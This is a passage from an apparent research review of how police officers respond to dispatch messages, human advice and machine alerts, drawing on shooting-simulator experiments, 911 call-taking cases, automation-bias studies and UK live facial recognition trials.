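Taylor attributes the result to confirmation bias. A hand coming out of a pocket is ambiguous for a fraction of a second, and the officer interprets it according to what they already expect. Taylor told the Inlander that when he asked officers afterwards why they had or hadn't shot, they often pointed to the man's movement, and none mentioned the dispatch call. Their answers are consistent with an influence they didn't notice, but also with police training, which teaches officers to justify force by what the suspect did. If officers are unaware of the influence, deciding to be sceptical won't do much to remove it.

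Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac (2018), in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, looked more closely at which part of the decision process the message affects. In their first study, 51 officers and 102 students saw photographs of men holding a handgun or something harmless, such as a wallet, and had 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Before each photograph, they read a short description of the man. On half the trials, the description included the word "armed", which was correct three times out of four.

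Participants wrongly chose to shoot unarmed men in 20.2 per cent of trials with the false warning, against 14.7 per cent of trials with no mention of a weapon. When the warning was true, it reduced errors on armed men from 22.0 to 15.9 per cent. Officers made fewer mistakes than students overall, but the analysis of errors showed no sign that the message affected them less. The effect persisted even though all the participants knew that the weapon information would "generally (but not always)" be correct.

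Johnson and colleagues then fitted the drift diffusion model, a standard model of quick decisions. In this model, a person starts somewhere between "shoot" and "don't shoot", takes in noisy evidence from the picture, and presses a button when the running total of evidence reaches either limit. A warning could move the starting point closer to "shoot" or change the drift rate, which is how strongly the evidence pushes the total in one direction. Researchers can distinguish these effects because the model uses response times as well as choices.

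The warning clearly changed the drift rate. When the warning was false, the sight of a harmless object pushed people less strongly towards "don't shoot". The starting point also moved but, oddly, it moved away from shooting. The researchers ran a second study, with points for shooting or holding fire, to check that their measure of the starting point worked. The measure did work, so the odd result was probably not just a measurement error.

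This matters for any safeguard that tells officers to look before they act. If a report only gave officers a head start towards one conclusion, a clear look could overcome it. But if it alters what they make of the look, then looking is a weaker check than it seems, at least when the thing in view is ambiguous and the time is short. (No message is likely to make a burgundy Lexus look like a grey GMC truck to someone who reads the plate.)

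The false warning added 5.5 percentage points to mistaken shootings in the computer task, compared with 34 in Taylor's simulator. The gap doesn't mean much, because the photographs in the computer task showed the object plainly, whereas Taylor's officers had to interpret a movement. Frayne and Clawson (2023), in *Use-Of-Force Decision-Making Processes*, object that officers don't typically shoot people just for having a gun, and that the photographs showed no threatening behaviour. They promote a scripted system for taking police calls, so they have a commercial interest in the wider subject, but their objection is fair.

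Few studies have followed up on Taylor's experiment, and some of the evidence conflicts with it. For his master's thesis, *Implicit Attitudes, Explicit Attitudes, and Priming*, Forepaugh (2020) put a small group of undergraduates through realistic simulations. Those he had led to expect a threat made more accurate decisions and were no more likely to shoot an unarmed suspect. A small sample can easily miss a real effect, and students aren't police officers, so this result is more a reason to replicate Taylor's experiment than to reject it.

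*Modeling police officers' deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator* (2025) had a large sample of 659 Milwaukee officers. They mistakenly shot unarmed black suspects more often than unarmed white ones, but only when the suspects were not behaving antagonistically. The modelling attributed this difference to how officers built up evidence during the encounter, not to an initial bias towards shooting. This supports the general account of how expectations work, but the researchers varied the suspect's race, the suspect's behaviour and the type of incident, not the wording of the dispatch.

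Training may make officers less attached to their first reading of a scene. J-PAL's *A Cognitive Training to Improve Police Decision-Making* (2025) reports that a programme for Chicago officers reduced uses of force, discretionary arrests and officer injuries. These results don't show whether the training would also make officers less influenced by false dispatch messages.

### What a call-taker does to a report

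The officers in these experiments all received a finished message. Jessica Gillooly, a sociologist who has worked as an emergency call-taker, studies how people produce that message. In *How 911 callers and call-takers impact police encounters with the public* (Gillooly, 2020), she examined the recordings behind the arrest of the Harvard professor Henry Louis Gates Jr. In July 2009, a woman in Cambridge, Massachusetts, called 911 about two men who had forced their way through the front door of a house. One was Gates, who lived there and whose door had jammed.

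The caller said that she didn't know what was happening, mentioned that the men had suitcases, and suggested twice that they might live there. The call-taker asked whether she thought they were breaking in, and she wouldn't agree. He tried again without success, then asked which apartment they "broke into". According to Gillooly, he could have chosen a lower category, such as suspicious circumstances or even help for a citizen. He seems to have chosen breaking and entering.

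The dispatcher then sent officers to a "possible" break-in by two suspects who had "barged" in and who "have suitcases". The caller had mentioned the suitcases as a sign that the men might live there, but the dispatcher left that explanation out. Without it, the suitcases sounded more like something burglars would carry. Sergeant James Crowley drove the wrong way down a one-way street to get there, and six minutes after the dispatch he arrested Gates for disorderly behaviour.

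A different message might not have prevented the arrest, since both men lost their tempers and many people saw racial bias in how Crowley treated Gates. One case can't show whether it would have. *Lights and Sirens* (Gillooly, 2022) provides quantitative evidence from 20,764 calls about mental health crises and public assaults at a dispatch centre in southeast Michigan.

Some call-takers marked the same kinds of call as high priority much more readily than others did, a tendency Gillooly calls alarmism. Callers don't choose who answers, so alarmist and relaxed call-takers should receive a similar mix of real emergencies. She used this near-random assignment as an instrumental variable, which let her compare calls that differed in priority because of who answered rather than because of what was happening at the scene.

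Officers at the scene were about 42 percentage points more likely to code an incident as high priority if the dispatch centre had done so, according to a summary by the Council on Criminal Justice (2024). The effect was much stronger for mental health calls than for assaults, perhaps because an assault leaves clearer signs of how serious it was.

The most natural explanation is that the call-taker's assessment shaped how officers saw the incident, but there are at least two others. Officers may simply leave the existing code in place, in which case the result would reflect how they handle paperwork rather than how they saw the incident. The police response may also make the incident worse. If several police cars arrive with sirens on, a distressed person may become more distressed, and an officer would then be right to code the incident as serious. The study didn't test whether alarmist call-takers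 lead to more use of force.

Gillooly, who has admitted to having been an alarmist herself, partly blames call-takers' tendency towards alarm on training. In *The first lesson of fielding 911 calls* (Gillooly, 2022), she says she was taught to send a high-priority response first and scale it down later. Call-takers also rarely learn how their calls turned out, so they get few chances to correct the habit. A summary of the article by her employer, Suffolk University (2022), describes how a veteran dispatcher responded to her report of a suspicious person by asking whether she was sure the caller didn't know the man. Call-takers get this kind of check only if a colleague thinks to question them.

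### The call about Tamir Rice

On 22 November 2014 a man phoned the emergency number about Tamir Rice, a twelve-year-old with a toy pistol at a Cleveland recreation centre. The caller said, "There is a guy with a pistol," and, "It's probably fake, but he's pointing it at everybody." He also said that the person was probably a juvenile. The Los Angeles Times published the call as *Hear the 911 call about Tamir Rice* (2014).

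CNN's *Police suspend dispatcher 8 days in Tamir Rice shooting* reports that Constance Hollinger, who took the call, did not pass on either of the caller's uses of "probably" to the colleague in the same dispatch operation who spoke to the officers. That colleague broadcast a top-priority call about a black male on a swing who "keeps pulling a gun out of his pants and pointing it at people". When the US Justice Department (2020) closed its investigation, it concluded that the two officers believed, as a result, that a grown man was waving a real gun about in a playground.

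The officers drove up close to Tamir. Officer Timothy Loehmann fired less than two seconds after opening the car door, and Tamir died. Both officers said they had seen him reach for the gun. The video was too poor to confirm or refute this, and federal prosecutors brought no charges.

People still disagree about whether the missing words mattered. Mother Jones quotes a defence of leaving them out, which is that any gun could be fake and plenty of juveniles carry real ones. That is a good reason to send a car, but it doesn't justify withholding the caller's doubt from the officers, who also have to decide how close to park and how long to watch. Dispatch experts told the magazine that such details would be important to relay.

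Better wording might not have saved Tamir. His toy looked almost exactly like a real pistol, he was tall for his age, and the caller had also described the scene as very frightening. Taylor compared "gun" with "phone", a much bigger difference than between "gun" and "gun, probably fake". Testing the second comparison would be cheap and would directly inform how dispatchers should word their messages.

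### Whose word the officer is taking

Officers do doubt some calls. Gillooly's 2020 article cites a study of Baltimore in which officers judged a call's legitimacy from details such as the type of incident and its location. It also cites research, mostly decades old, in which officers at some centres downgraded between 20 and 40 per cent of crime calls once they reached the scene. This is compatible with Taylor's results, because an officer can drop a false report after ten minutes of talking to people but acts on it when there is only a second to interpret a hand movement.

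Officers usually hear a caller's report from a dispatcher, a colleague with a calm voice and no apparent reason to lie, and seldom hear the caller. The officers Taylor studied may have been trusting the dispatcher. If so, even if police are warier of callers than of machines, that suspicion may have little effect in the field, and officers could give the same trust to a camera's alert that arrives over the same radio.

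It is therefore still unproven that officers respond differently to machines than to human callers, and any difference could go either way. If Taylor's officers had heard that a camera had detected the gun, more than 62 per cent might have shot the man with the phone. Officers who had responded to several false camera alerts might have shot less often. Repeating Taylor's experiment with one group told that the report came from a camera would be close to the direct test described earlier.

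## Experiments comparing machine advice with human advice

The officers in Taylor's experiment all heard from a dispatcher. In other experiments, researchers gave people the same advice and changed only whether they thought it came from software or a person. The participants were cadets, civil servants and members of the public, not police on patrol, and the source usually made little difference. Experiments with Dutch police used only machine advice, so they can't show which source officers trust more, but they suggest that officers trust a machine more when its advice matches their own judgment.

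### Friend or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 experiment that asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from an adviser. In May 2025, Horowitz, Kahn and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares the cadets with 702 of the original participants, all of whom were 25 or under and had some university education.

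Participants learned to tell their own side's planes from the enemy's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden planes, with seven or ten seconds to look at each. They gave an answer, usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They also read either that the adviser had completed extensive testing and training or that this was still under way. The advice was right about half the time, at random.

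Cadets changed their answer in 6.5 per cent of rounds with AI advice and 6.1 per cent of rounds with human advice. For the young members of the public, the figures were 12.1 and 11.1 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. The cadets received each kind of advice in about a thousand rounds, which gives a margin of error of roughly two percentage points on the difference, so a strong preference for the machine would probably have shown up. The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high, so the similarity between the sources is more certain than the rates themselves. Among all 9,000 original participants, the differences between types of adviser were statistically significant, but even very small differences can be significant in a sample that large.

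The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had plenty of testing and training, and in 4.6 per cent when it didn't. The young public hardly distinguished between the two kinds of adviser. The cadets' result is encouraging if officers are to match their trust to a system's record, though the cadets had the information in front of them whenever they needed it.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check every feature against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of rounds and members of the public in 9.0 per cent. These figures understate the problem because they appear to include rounds in which the AI was right, where this mistake was impossible. For rounds with wrong AI advice, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

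The researchers think West Point's training may explain the cadets' resistance. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. Adjusting for practice scores didn't remove the gap in resistance, but the two groups differed in other ways too. The cadets took the survey three years after the public, when chatbots were familiar. The paper also gives no matching figure for wrong advice from the human analyst, so the cadets may have resisted that just as well.

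The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds, and concludes that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. This looks doubtful, because the researchers seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44 per cent of them, there were about 520 easier rounds with AI advice, and the researchers counted 516. A cadet who correctly spotted an enemy plane, was told the same by the AI and left the answer alone would then have been counted as rejecting its advice.

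### Predictions about teachers

The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands to look for automation bias in the kind of decisions that public bodies make about people. Their experiments are part of the background to *'Just like I thought'*, the police study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen.

In the first experiment, 605 participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance alongside other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Automation bias should have made the first group rely on the prediction more, but Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence that it did.

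The second experiment, which had 904 participants and also varied the teacher's ethnic background, gave the same result. Participants were more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This selective adherence was about as strong for the human expert's advice as for the algorithm's.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no automation bias either, and this time no selective adherence. The Netherlands had just been through the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. They may be right, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result. Selective adherence by ethnic stereotype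 has therefore appeared in one of the two experiments that tested for it.

The negative finding on automation bias is more reliable, since none of the three experiments found the bias. It applies to people who had time to read and could see the conflicting evidence beside the prediction.

### Two faces and a label

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested a task closer to a detective's review of a facial recognition match. They showed 376 paid volunteers in Maryland 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. Volunteers rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that the faces belonged to different people to absolutely certain that they belonged to the same person. One group saw only the faces. The other two groups also saw a label on each pair saying "same person" or "different people", presented to one group as a computer's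 earlier decision and to the other as a human's. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the rest, so the labels gave no information about the correct answer.

Labels influenced volunteers' judgments of whether two faces belonged to the same person. When the faces belonged to different people, volunteers wrongly judged them to be the same person 25 per cent of the time if the pair was labelled "same", 17 per cent if it was labelled "different" and 19 per cent if it had no label. The difference in error rates between the two labels was 8.7 percentage points when the labels came from a computer and 8.3 when they came from a human.

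Those two gaps are almost identical, but the experiment was too small to show that the true effects are equally close. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the difference between them is about nine points either way, as large as the effect itself. The finding rules out a very large difference between human and machine labels, but not a moderate one.

The volunteers' stated trust didn't predict their behaviour. Asked beforehand, 18 per cent of the human group said they did not trust a human to identify a person, and 8 per cent of the computer group said the same of a computer, but the labels moved both groups about equally. The aircraft experiment has a similar mismatch. Among the young public, those who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, yet they switched for the AI only one point more often than for the analyst. A survey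 asking officers whether they trust machines would therefore be a poor guide to what they do with an alert.

Howard and colleagues also asked how the label had its effect. Perhaps people glanced at it and paid less attention to the faces, as earlier researchers had suggested. Or perhaps they looked just as hard but needed less resemblance before saying "same". Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgements, separates the two. Let H be the share of true matches that people call a match, F the share of non-matches that they call a match, and z the function that turns a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then:

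- sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), measures how well people tell matches from non-matches;
- criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures how much resemblance they demand, with a lower value meaning that they say "same" more readily.

Sensitivity was 1.24 with the "same" label and 1.38 with the "different" label, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The criterion was 0.05 with "same" and 0.27 with "different", a difference unlikely to be due to chance. So volunteers could tell the faces apart about as well as before, but the label changed how much resemblance they needed to judge that two faces were the same person. On average, it moved their ratings by 0.39 of a step on the scale, and by as much as a full step near the middle, such as from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that it was the same person.

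Looking at the faces was not enough to protect these volunteers from the software's influence, even though they had no time limit. Looking was also not enough in the shooting task that Johnson and colleagues ran. A reviewer who judges the faces before learning what the software decided would avoid the problem, at least if the reviewer doesn't already know that the software selected the pair.

People can also trust a face-matching system too little. *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) tested a simulated system with accuracy modelled on that of a state-of-the-art real one. People using it performed worse than the system would have done alone, because they often overturned its decisions. This is compatible with the evidence of too much trust, because someone who lets a label slightly influence their judgement is trusting it too much if it is random,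 and too little if it is nearly always right.

### Dutch officers and a robber's escape route

Selten and colleagues tested 124 Dutch police officers with a made-up system for choosing where to position a police unit after a crime, similar to one the Dutch police were developing. Each officer read descriptions of up to three incidents (a burglary, a stabbing and a robbery at a cash machine) and saw a map with two places where they might help seal off the area. The system predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of the places.

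The experiment varied whether the recommendation fitted officers' professional judgement and whether it came with a short explanation. In earlier interviews, for example, officers had said that cash machine robbers almost always flee in fast cars by motorway, so the place near the motorway counted as the fitting choice. No group received the same advice from a human.

Officers rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7. When the advice fitted their judgement, trust averaged 5.26 without an explanation and 5.25 with one. When it didn't fit, trust averaged 4.73 without an explanation and 4.98 with one. The effect of fit was statistically significant, but the effect of explanations was not.

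Selten and colleagues conclude that officers do not blindly trust AI but follow it when it confirms what they already thought. This is probably the best-known result on police and machine advice. The difference in trust is real, but it is only about a third to a half of a point, and officers' trust in advice that contradicted their judgement was still above the midpoint of the scale. They seem to have trusted the system mildly in general and a bit more when it agreed with them.

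The evidence that officers followed fitting advice is also indirect. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to choose the recommended place, with the odds rising by a little over a quarter for each extra point of trust, but the result was only just significant (p = 0.045). This correlation doesn't directly test whether fitting advice changed more officers' choices. The researchers also gave some officers no recommendation, but left that group out of the analysis because it didn't bear on their hypotheses. Including it would have shown how many officers would have picked the same place unaided.

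This experiment also could not have detected automation bias in the strict sense, because neither place was the right answer, so the machine was never clearly wrong. An officer who sent a unit to the less obvious place on the system's recommendation might have been deferring to a machine, or might have reasonably thought that the system had information about escape routes.

Preferring advice that agrees with you is sometimes reasonable. If an officer has good grounds for expecting robbers to take the motorway, and knows nothing about how accurate the software is, it is reasonable to discount a recommendation to watch a back road, because the recommendation is some evidence that the software is poor. The preference becomes a problem when the officer's expectation is unfounded. In the teacher experiment, the expectation was a stereotype, and the advice gave people an apparently neutral reason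 to act on it. Relying on officers' own judgement to catch the machine's errors therefore works where that judgement is good, but fails where officer and machine share a prejudice.

Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, also studied Dutch police, but recruited 12 retired officers because serving ones were reluctant to take part during the debate over the European Union's AI Act. They compared these officers with 180 members of the public who had never worked for the police. In each of eight rounds, participants had up to three minutes. They used a map and invented diary notes to choose which of several crime hotspots to patrol, then saw an AI assistant's choice and made a final decision. Again, nobody received the same recommendation from a human.

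The retired officers picked the correct hotspot in about four rounds out of eight, and the public in about three. The researchers had fixed the answers in advance so that the assistant was right in four rounds and the diary notes in five. Always following the notes would have beaten both groups, and always following the assistant would have matched the retired officers. This shows that having both sources did not help people work out which one to believe. It doesn't show that officers are bad at choosing hotspots, because the correct answers came from the researchers' design and not from real crimes.

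Half of the retired officers wrote that they followed their own reasoning first, then looked at the assistant's recommendation. Some liked the recommendation when it matched their view, which fits Selten and colleagues' result. With 12 people, the study adds only a little evidence.

### Do explanations help?

People who design decision software often hope that explanations will make users follow good advice and question bad advice. Neither Dutch experiment supports that.

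Mehrotra and colleagues compared three types of explanation (text, a visual display and a combination of the two) with no explanation. The explanations listed the factors behind the choice, such as past crimes or the weather, and gave a confidence score. Members of the public rated the visual and combined versions as more useful than no explanation, but none of the versions made their trust more appropriate by any of the study's measures. Retired officers who saw the combined version reported more trust (61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other versions) but did not make better decisions. The difference in trust is based on about three people per version, because 12 retired officers were split across four versions.

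Explanations can also do harm. Twelve members of the public said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they went along with the assistant because checking it was too much work. Selten and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which explanations helped people spot a system's mistakes and another in which explanations led people to follow incorrect recommendations.

These results were probably disappointing because the explanations gave people little they could use to test the advice. In the robbery scenario, officers read that the system had recommended the place near the motorway because robbers often flee that way. Most of them already knew this, and it is true whether or not these particular robbers took the motorway. With a still image from a gun detection camera, by contrast, an officer can see if the supposed gun is an umbrella. The failure of explanations is therefore no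 reason to stop sending officers the picture. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2025 review with a similar conclusion, that the most effective designs get people to verify the machine's output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can encourage misplaced trust.

### Why the results differ

Across these experiments, people resisted machine advice, were quietly swayed by it, or used it selectively. The timing of the advice probably explains some of this variation. In the aircraft and hotspot experiments, people committed to an answer before seeing the machine's, so they had a position to defend and could easily see when the machine disagreed. In the face experiment, the label appeared with the faces, and it shifted people's judgement when they had no earlier answer to compare it with. Taylor's officers heard the message before they saw the man, and the message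 had a large effect.

Gun and gunshot alerts resemble Taylor's set-up most. An officer sent to a gunshot alert had no opinion about that street before the alert. De-Arteaga and colleagues list the level of automation as another clue to whether people will over-rely on a system or reject it. A program that comments on a person's own answer leaves more of the work to that person than one that raises the alarm by itself. So the low rate at which cadets followed wrong advice may understate how often officers would follow wrong alerts.

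Prior beliefs about the place or the person matter in another way. An officer may have no view on whether someone has just fired a gun in a particular street but a strong view of the street itself. Through selective adherence, the officer could then take alerts more seriously when they fit that view. The Dutch experiments make this a reasonable suspicion, though none of them tested it with alerts.

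The experiments also differed in how much effort checking took. Cadets could compare a wing with a guide on the screen. Effort made a difference in the 2,784-person experiment from the *International AI Safety Report*, mentioned earlier. That experiment didn't compare machine advice with human advice, so people might put as little effort into correcting a colleague. But it suggests that results from easy checks won't carry over to hard ones. An officer can compare a number plate with the one on the screen in a few seconds, but can't tell from a dot on a map whether a bang was a firework.

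The effect of time pressure is harder to assess. In line with earlier research on over-reliance, Howard and colleagues expected people in a hurry to miss more of a facial recognition system's false matches. But the cadets mostly stuck to their answers despite having only seconds per plane, and the labels swayed the volunteers in the face experiment even though they had no time limit. The two tasks differed in almost everything else, so these results don't show that hurry is harmless. Isolating its effect would require giving the same people the same advice with different deadlines, and none of these experiments reported such a comparison between human and machine advice.

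Experience with AI may also affect how much people rely on its advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's sample of 9,000, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI leaned slightly towards rejecting its advice, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and that tendency levelled off among those who knew most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding of a subject. If it holds for police, officers given an hour's introduction to a new alert system could trust it more than officers given none. However, background in AI did not predict whether the cadets and the young members of the public followed wrong advice, so Horowitz and Kahn's finding is a weak basis for designing a training course.

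### From a screen to an armed response

None of these experiments gave police officers or other responders the same message and told some that software had sent it and others that a caller had. In the closest comparisons, the human source was an analyst, an expert or an unnamed person who had already looked at the faces, which is very different from a member of the public phoning about a gun.

The similar results for human and machine advice don't settle whether officers trust machines more than callers. People may follow an algorithm about as readily as an expert and still follow both more readily than a stranger on the phone. If they do, these experiments would still have produced the same results.

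Most of the studies relied on vignettes, short written scenarios with a question at the end. Vignettes are cheap and easy to control, but they put officers in no danger. Mistakes also had minor consequences. The hotspot players lost ten points for a wrong choice, and the cadets earned a tiny amount of course credit for finishing, whatever they answered. An officer walking towards a reported gun has to weigh the chance of shooting an innocent person against the chance of being shot. Fear of either outcome might make officers treat any report of a gun as true, whatever its source, which would shrink the difference between sources. It might equally make them rely more on a machine because it seems precise, and researchers can't determine which from a written scenario.

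The response options were also too simple. Participants could only keep or change an answer, pick one of two places, or mark a scale. Officers at a real scene can park further away, watch from behind a wall, or ask the dispatcher to find out more, and much of the caution that people fear losing consists of small choices like these. Selten and colleagues measured where officers would go, which is useful for deciding how to send units, but not whether they would arrive with their guns drawn.

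None of the studies followed people through months of use. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias occurs mainly in fields with a long history of highly reliable systems, and such systems are still new to front-line police. The cadet experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because nobody had the chance to notice a threat that the adviser had not mentioned.

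## Observation of officers at work: how often they overrule the machine

In 2018 and 2019 a sociologist sat with London police officers while live facial recognition cameras compared passers-by with a watchlist and alerted the officers to possible matches. Unlike the participants in the experiments, these officers had to decide, often within seconds, whether colleagues should stop a real person. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) follows each alert from the camera to the identity check. It counts how often officers overruled the software and, when they stopped someone, how often the match was correct.

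### Forty-two alerts

The Metropolitan Police ran ten test deployments between 2016 and 2019. Pete Fussey watched the last six in full, and Daragh Murray led the legal analysis. A public research council paid for their work. The officers knew Fussey was there, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The software scored how similar each face was to a watchlist photograph, from 0 to 1, and sent an alert if the score was 0.55 or higher. Officers in a control room, usually a van, looked at the two images and decided whether the match was credible "on the balance of probability", meaning more likely right than wrong. If so, they radioed a description to colleagues nearby, who looked for the person and asked for identification.

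The six deployments produced 46 alerts. Fussey and Murray set aside three that arrived before the street teams were ready and one repeat alert about a person officers had already stopped. Of the remaining 42, officers rejected 16 and tried to stop someone after the other 26. They lost four people in the crowd and checked the identity of 22. The software had matched 14 of those 22 wrongly and eight correctly.

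| Deployment | Usable alerts | Rejected | Lost in the crowd | Stopped, wrong match | Stopped, right match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, 28 June 2018 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, 26 July 2018 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Romford, 31 January 2019 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Romford, 14 February 2019 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
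| Total | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

These results come from 2018 and 2019 software, so they are a poor guide to how often today's systems are wrong. They are more useful as evidence about the officers. An officer who accepts only matches that are more likely right than wrong should be right well over half the time, but these officers were right in 36 per cent of their stops.

Fussey and Murray, in *Policing Uses of Live Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom*, later wrote that the officers had "overwhelmingly overestimated" the system's credibility and tended to defer to it. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 22 stops. Even if each accepted match had an even chance of being right, eight or fewer would be correct by chance about one time in seven.

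Officers also rejected 16 matches, but nobody checked the identities of the people involved, so it isn't known how many of those rejections were right. If all of them were, officers caught 16 of 30 false alerts. Leaving out the four people they lost, their screening would then have raised the share of correct matches from 8 in 38 to 8 in 22, a real improvement, though most stops were still wrong.

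That is the most favourable reading, and some of the rejections may have been mistakes. At the second Romford deployment, control room staff dismissed a match that street officers acted on anyway, and the identity check confirmed that the match was correct.

Even a correct match didn't always give officers a good reason for the stop, because comparing faces doesn't show whether the watchlist record is up to date. At Romford, the software correctly recognised someone whose case the courts had already dealt with but who was still on an out-of-date watchlist. In Soho, another correctly matched person said the courts had already dealt with the offence on the watchlist. Officers checked, found that the person was wanted for a lesser offence, and made an arrest for that.

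### The presumption to intervene

Fussey and Murray concluded that the officers worked with a "presumption to intervene". This presumption came from several working practices, most of which had a sensible purpose.

The control room was supposed to decide before calling the street team. In practice, its officers sometimes radioed a description while they were still deciding, which gave them time to think without losing sight of the person. Each time, the street team tried to stop the person, even when the control room eventually decided that the match was not credible. Fussey and Murray suggest that the radio message should have made clear whether to watch the person or stop them.

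Disagreements also ended in a stop. When officers in the van at the second Romford deployment couldn't agree about a woman's face, they asked the street team to intervene, and this became their policy whenever opinion was split. (The team lost her in the crowd, and the officers then decided that she was not the person on the watchlist.)

The handheld devices also pushed officers towards acting on alerts. They had mostly failed at Stratford and in Soho, but they worked at Romford, where street officers received each alert at the same time as the control room. The devices had no threshold, so they showed a list of possible matches, highest score first, that included watchlist entries scoring below 0.55, too low to trigger an alert in the van.

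The force had intended the devices partly as a second check, so that a street officer could compare the photograph with the person and call off a mistaken stop. But street officers never rejected a control room decision to stop someone, and they frequently overruled decisions not to. At the second Romford deployment they made the decisive choice on at least five occasions and were right twice.

A second opinion protects people only if both officers have to agree. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two officers each independently accept half of all false matches. They will stop a quarter of the wrongly matched people if both must accept the match, but three-quarters if either can order a stop alone. At Romford either officer could order a stop alone, so the second check made stops more likely.

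One of the three mistakes involved a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Street officers saw the alert on a handheld device and didn't wait for the control room, which later judged the match not credible. Five plain-clothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street. Fussey, who was close by, describes him as visibly distressed.

### Seconds to decide

Where the officers stood affected how much time there was to consider an alert. At Stratford the street team waited directly under the cameras or a few metres behind them, so a matched person reached the team within seconds of the alert. Placing the team further away would have given the control room more time but increased the chance of losing the person.

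Equipment failures made this worse. In Soho on 17 December, an officer tried to radio a description, found that neither the radio nor the tablets worked, and ran after the man himself. He had decided almost instantly. When officers later had time to compare the images, they saw that the man in the watchlist photograph had moles that the man in the street lacked, and that their eyes were different colours.

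This is the trial's clearest example of automation bias in the strict sense, because the information that contradicted the match was on the screen. But the officer was also in a hurry and had a broken radio, and he might have run just as quickly after someone a colleague claimed to recognise.

Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion* describes the presumption to intervene as a form of automation bias. The evidence doesn't fully support that, because an officer can doubt a match and still order a stop if the team's rule is to stop when in doubt. That rule may be reasonable if the suspect is violent and the check takes a minute. The better objection is that the check often takes longer, as it did for the boy in Romford. Computer Weekly also cites a September 2025 paper by Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li, who argue that an alert alone does not amount to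 reasonable suspicion in English law, so a matched person has no duty to answer questions. At one of the Romford deployments, people who refused a fingerprint scan in the street faced possible arrest and a trip to a police station.

### Mixed messages at the briefings

At every briefing that Fussey attended, officers were told never to treat an alert as "a sole indication" of a correct match and to make further checks. But at the briefing for the first Stratford deployment, an officer also said the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". A month later, another officer said the technology was "very accurate, despite misinformation".

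Even if the first claim had been true, it would have described the share of people on the watchlist that the system caught, not the share of its alerts that were correct. An officer who hears "100% effective" is unlikely to make that distinction. At Stratford, all five people officers stopped were wrong matches.

Fussey and Murray observed that the people operating the system had more nuanced views than the briefings conveyed, and that the overconfidence faded in later deployments. They didn't test whether the claims changed any decisions. Still, the trial is a useful example of a correct instruction losing some of its force because of what else officers hear alongside it.

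### The first rejection

Officers accepted the first seven usable alerts, and six of them were wrong. The first rejection came midway through the third observed deployment, on 17 December 2018, when the software matched a passer-by to a photograph of a much older woman. From that alert onwards, officers rejected 16 of 35 alerts and stopped 15 people, seven of them correctly.

The best evidence in the trial against simple deference is that officers began to question the software's alerts after going along with them for nearly three deployments. Fussey and Murray saw officers become more confident in their own judgement as they gained experience.

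The rejection rate did not rise steadily, however. Officers rejected eight of the 14 alerts in Soho but only eight of 23 at Romford. The handheld devices explain part of the difference, because some matches that the control room rejected still led to stops. The force had also installed better cameras before Romford, so the alerts may have been more convincing. With so few alerts, either explanation could be right.

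### Rejecting thousands of alerts in South Wales

South Wales Police ran the other large British trial, and its officers behaved quite differently. The force funded an evaluation of the trial by Bethan Davies, Martin Innes and Andrew Dawson. Davies and Innes later combined its findings with Fussey's in *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, which reports the share of alerts that operators judged credible at 12 events or series of events between May 2017 and March 2018.

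During the Champions League football final in Cardiff and the days before it, the system produced 2,632 alerts. Operators judged 78 of them (3 per cent) credible. At all other events, they accepted 80 of 268 alerts (30 per cent). London's officers accepted 62 per cent of alerts.

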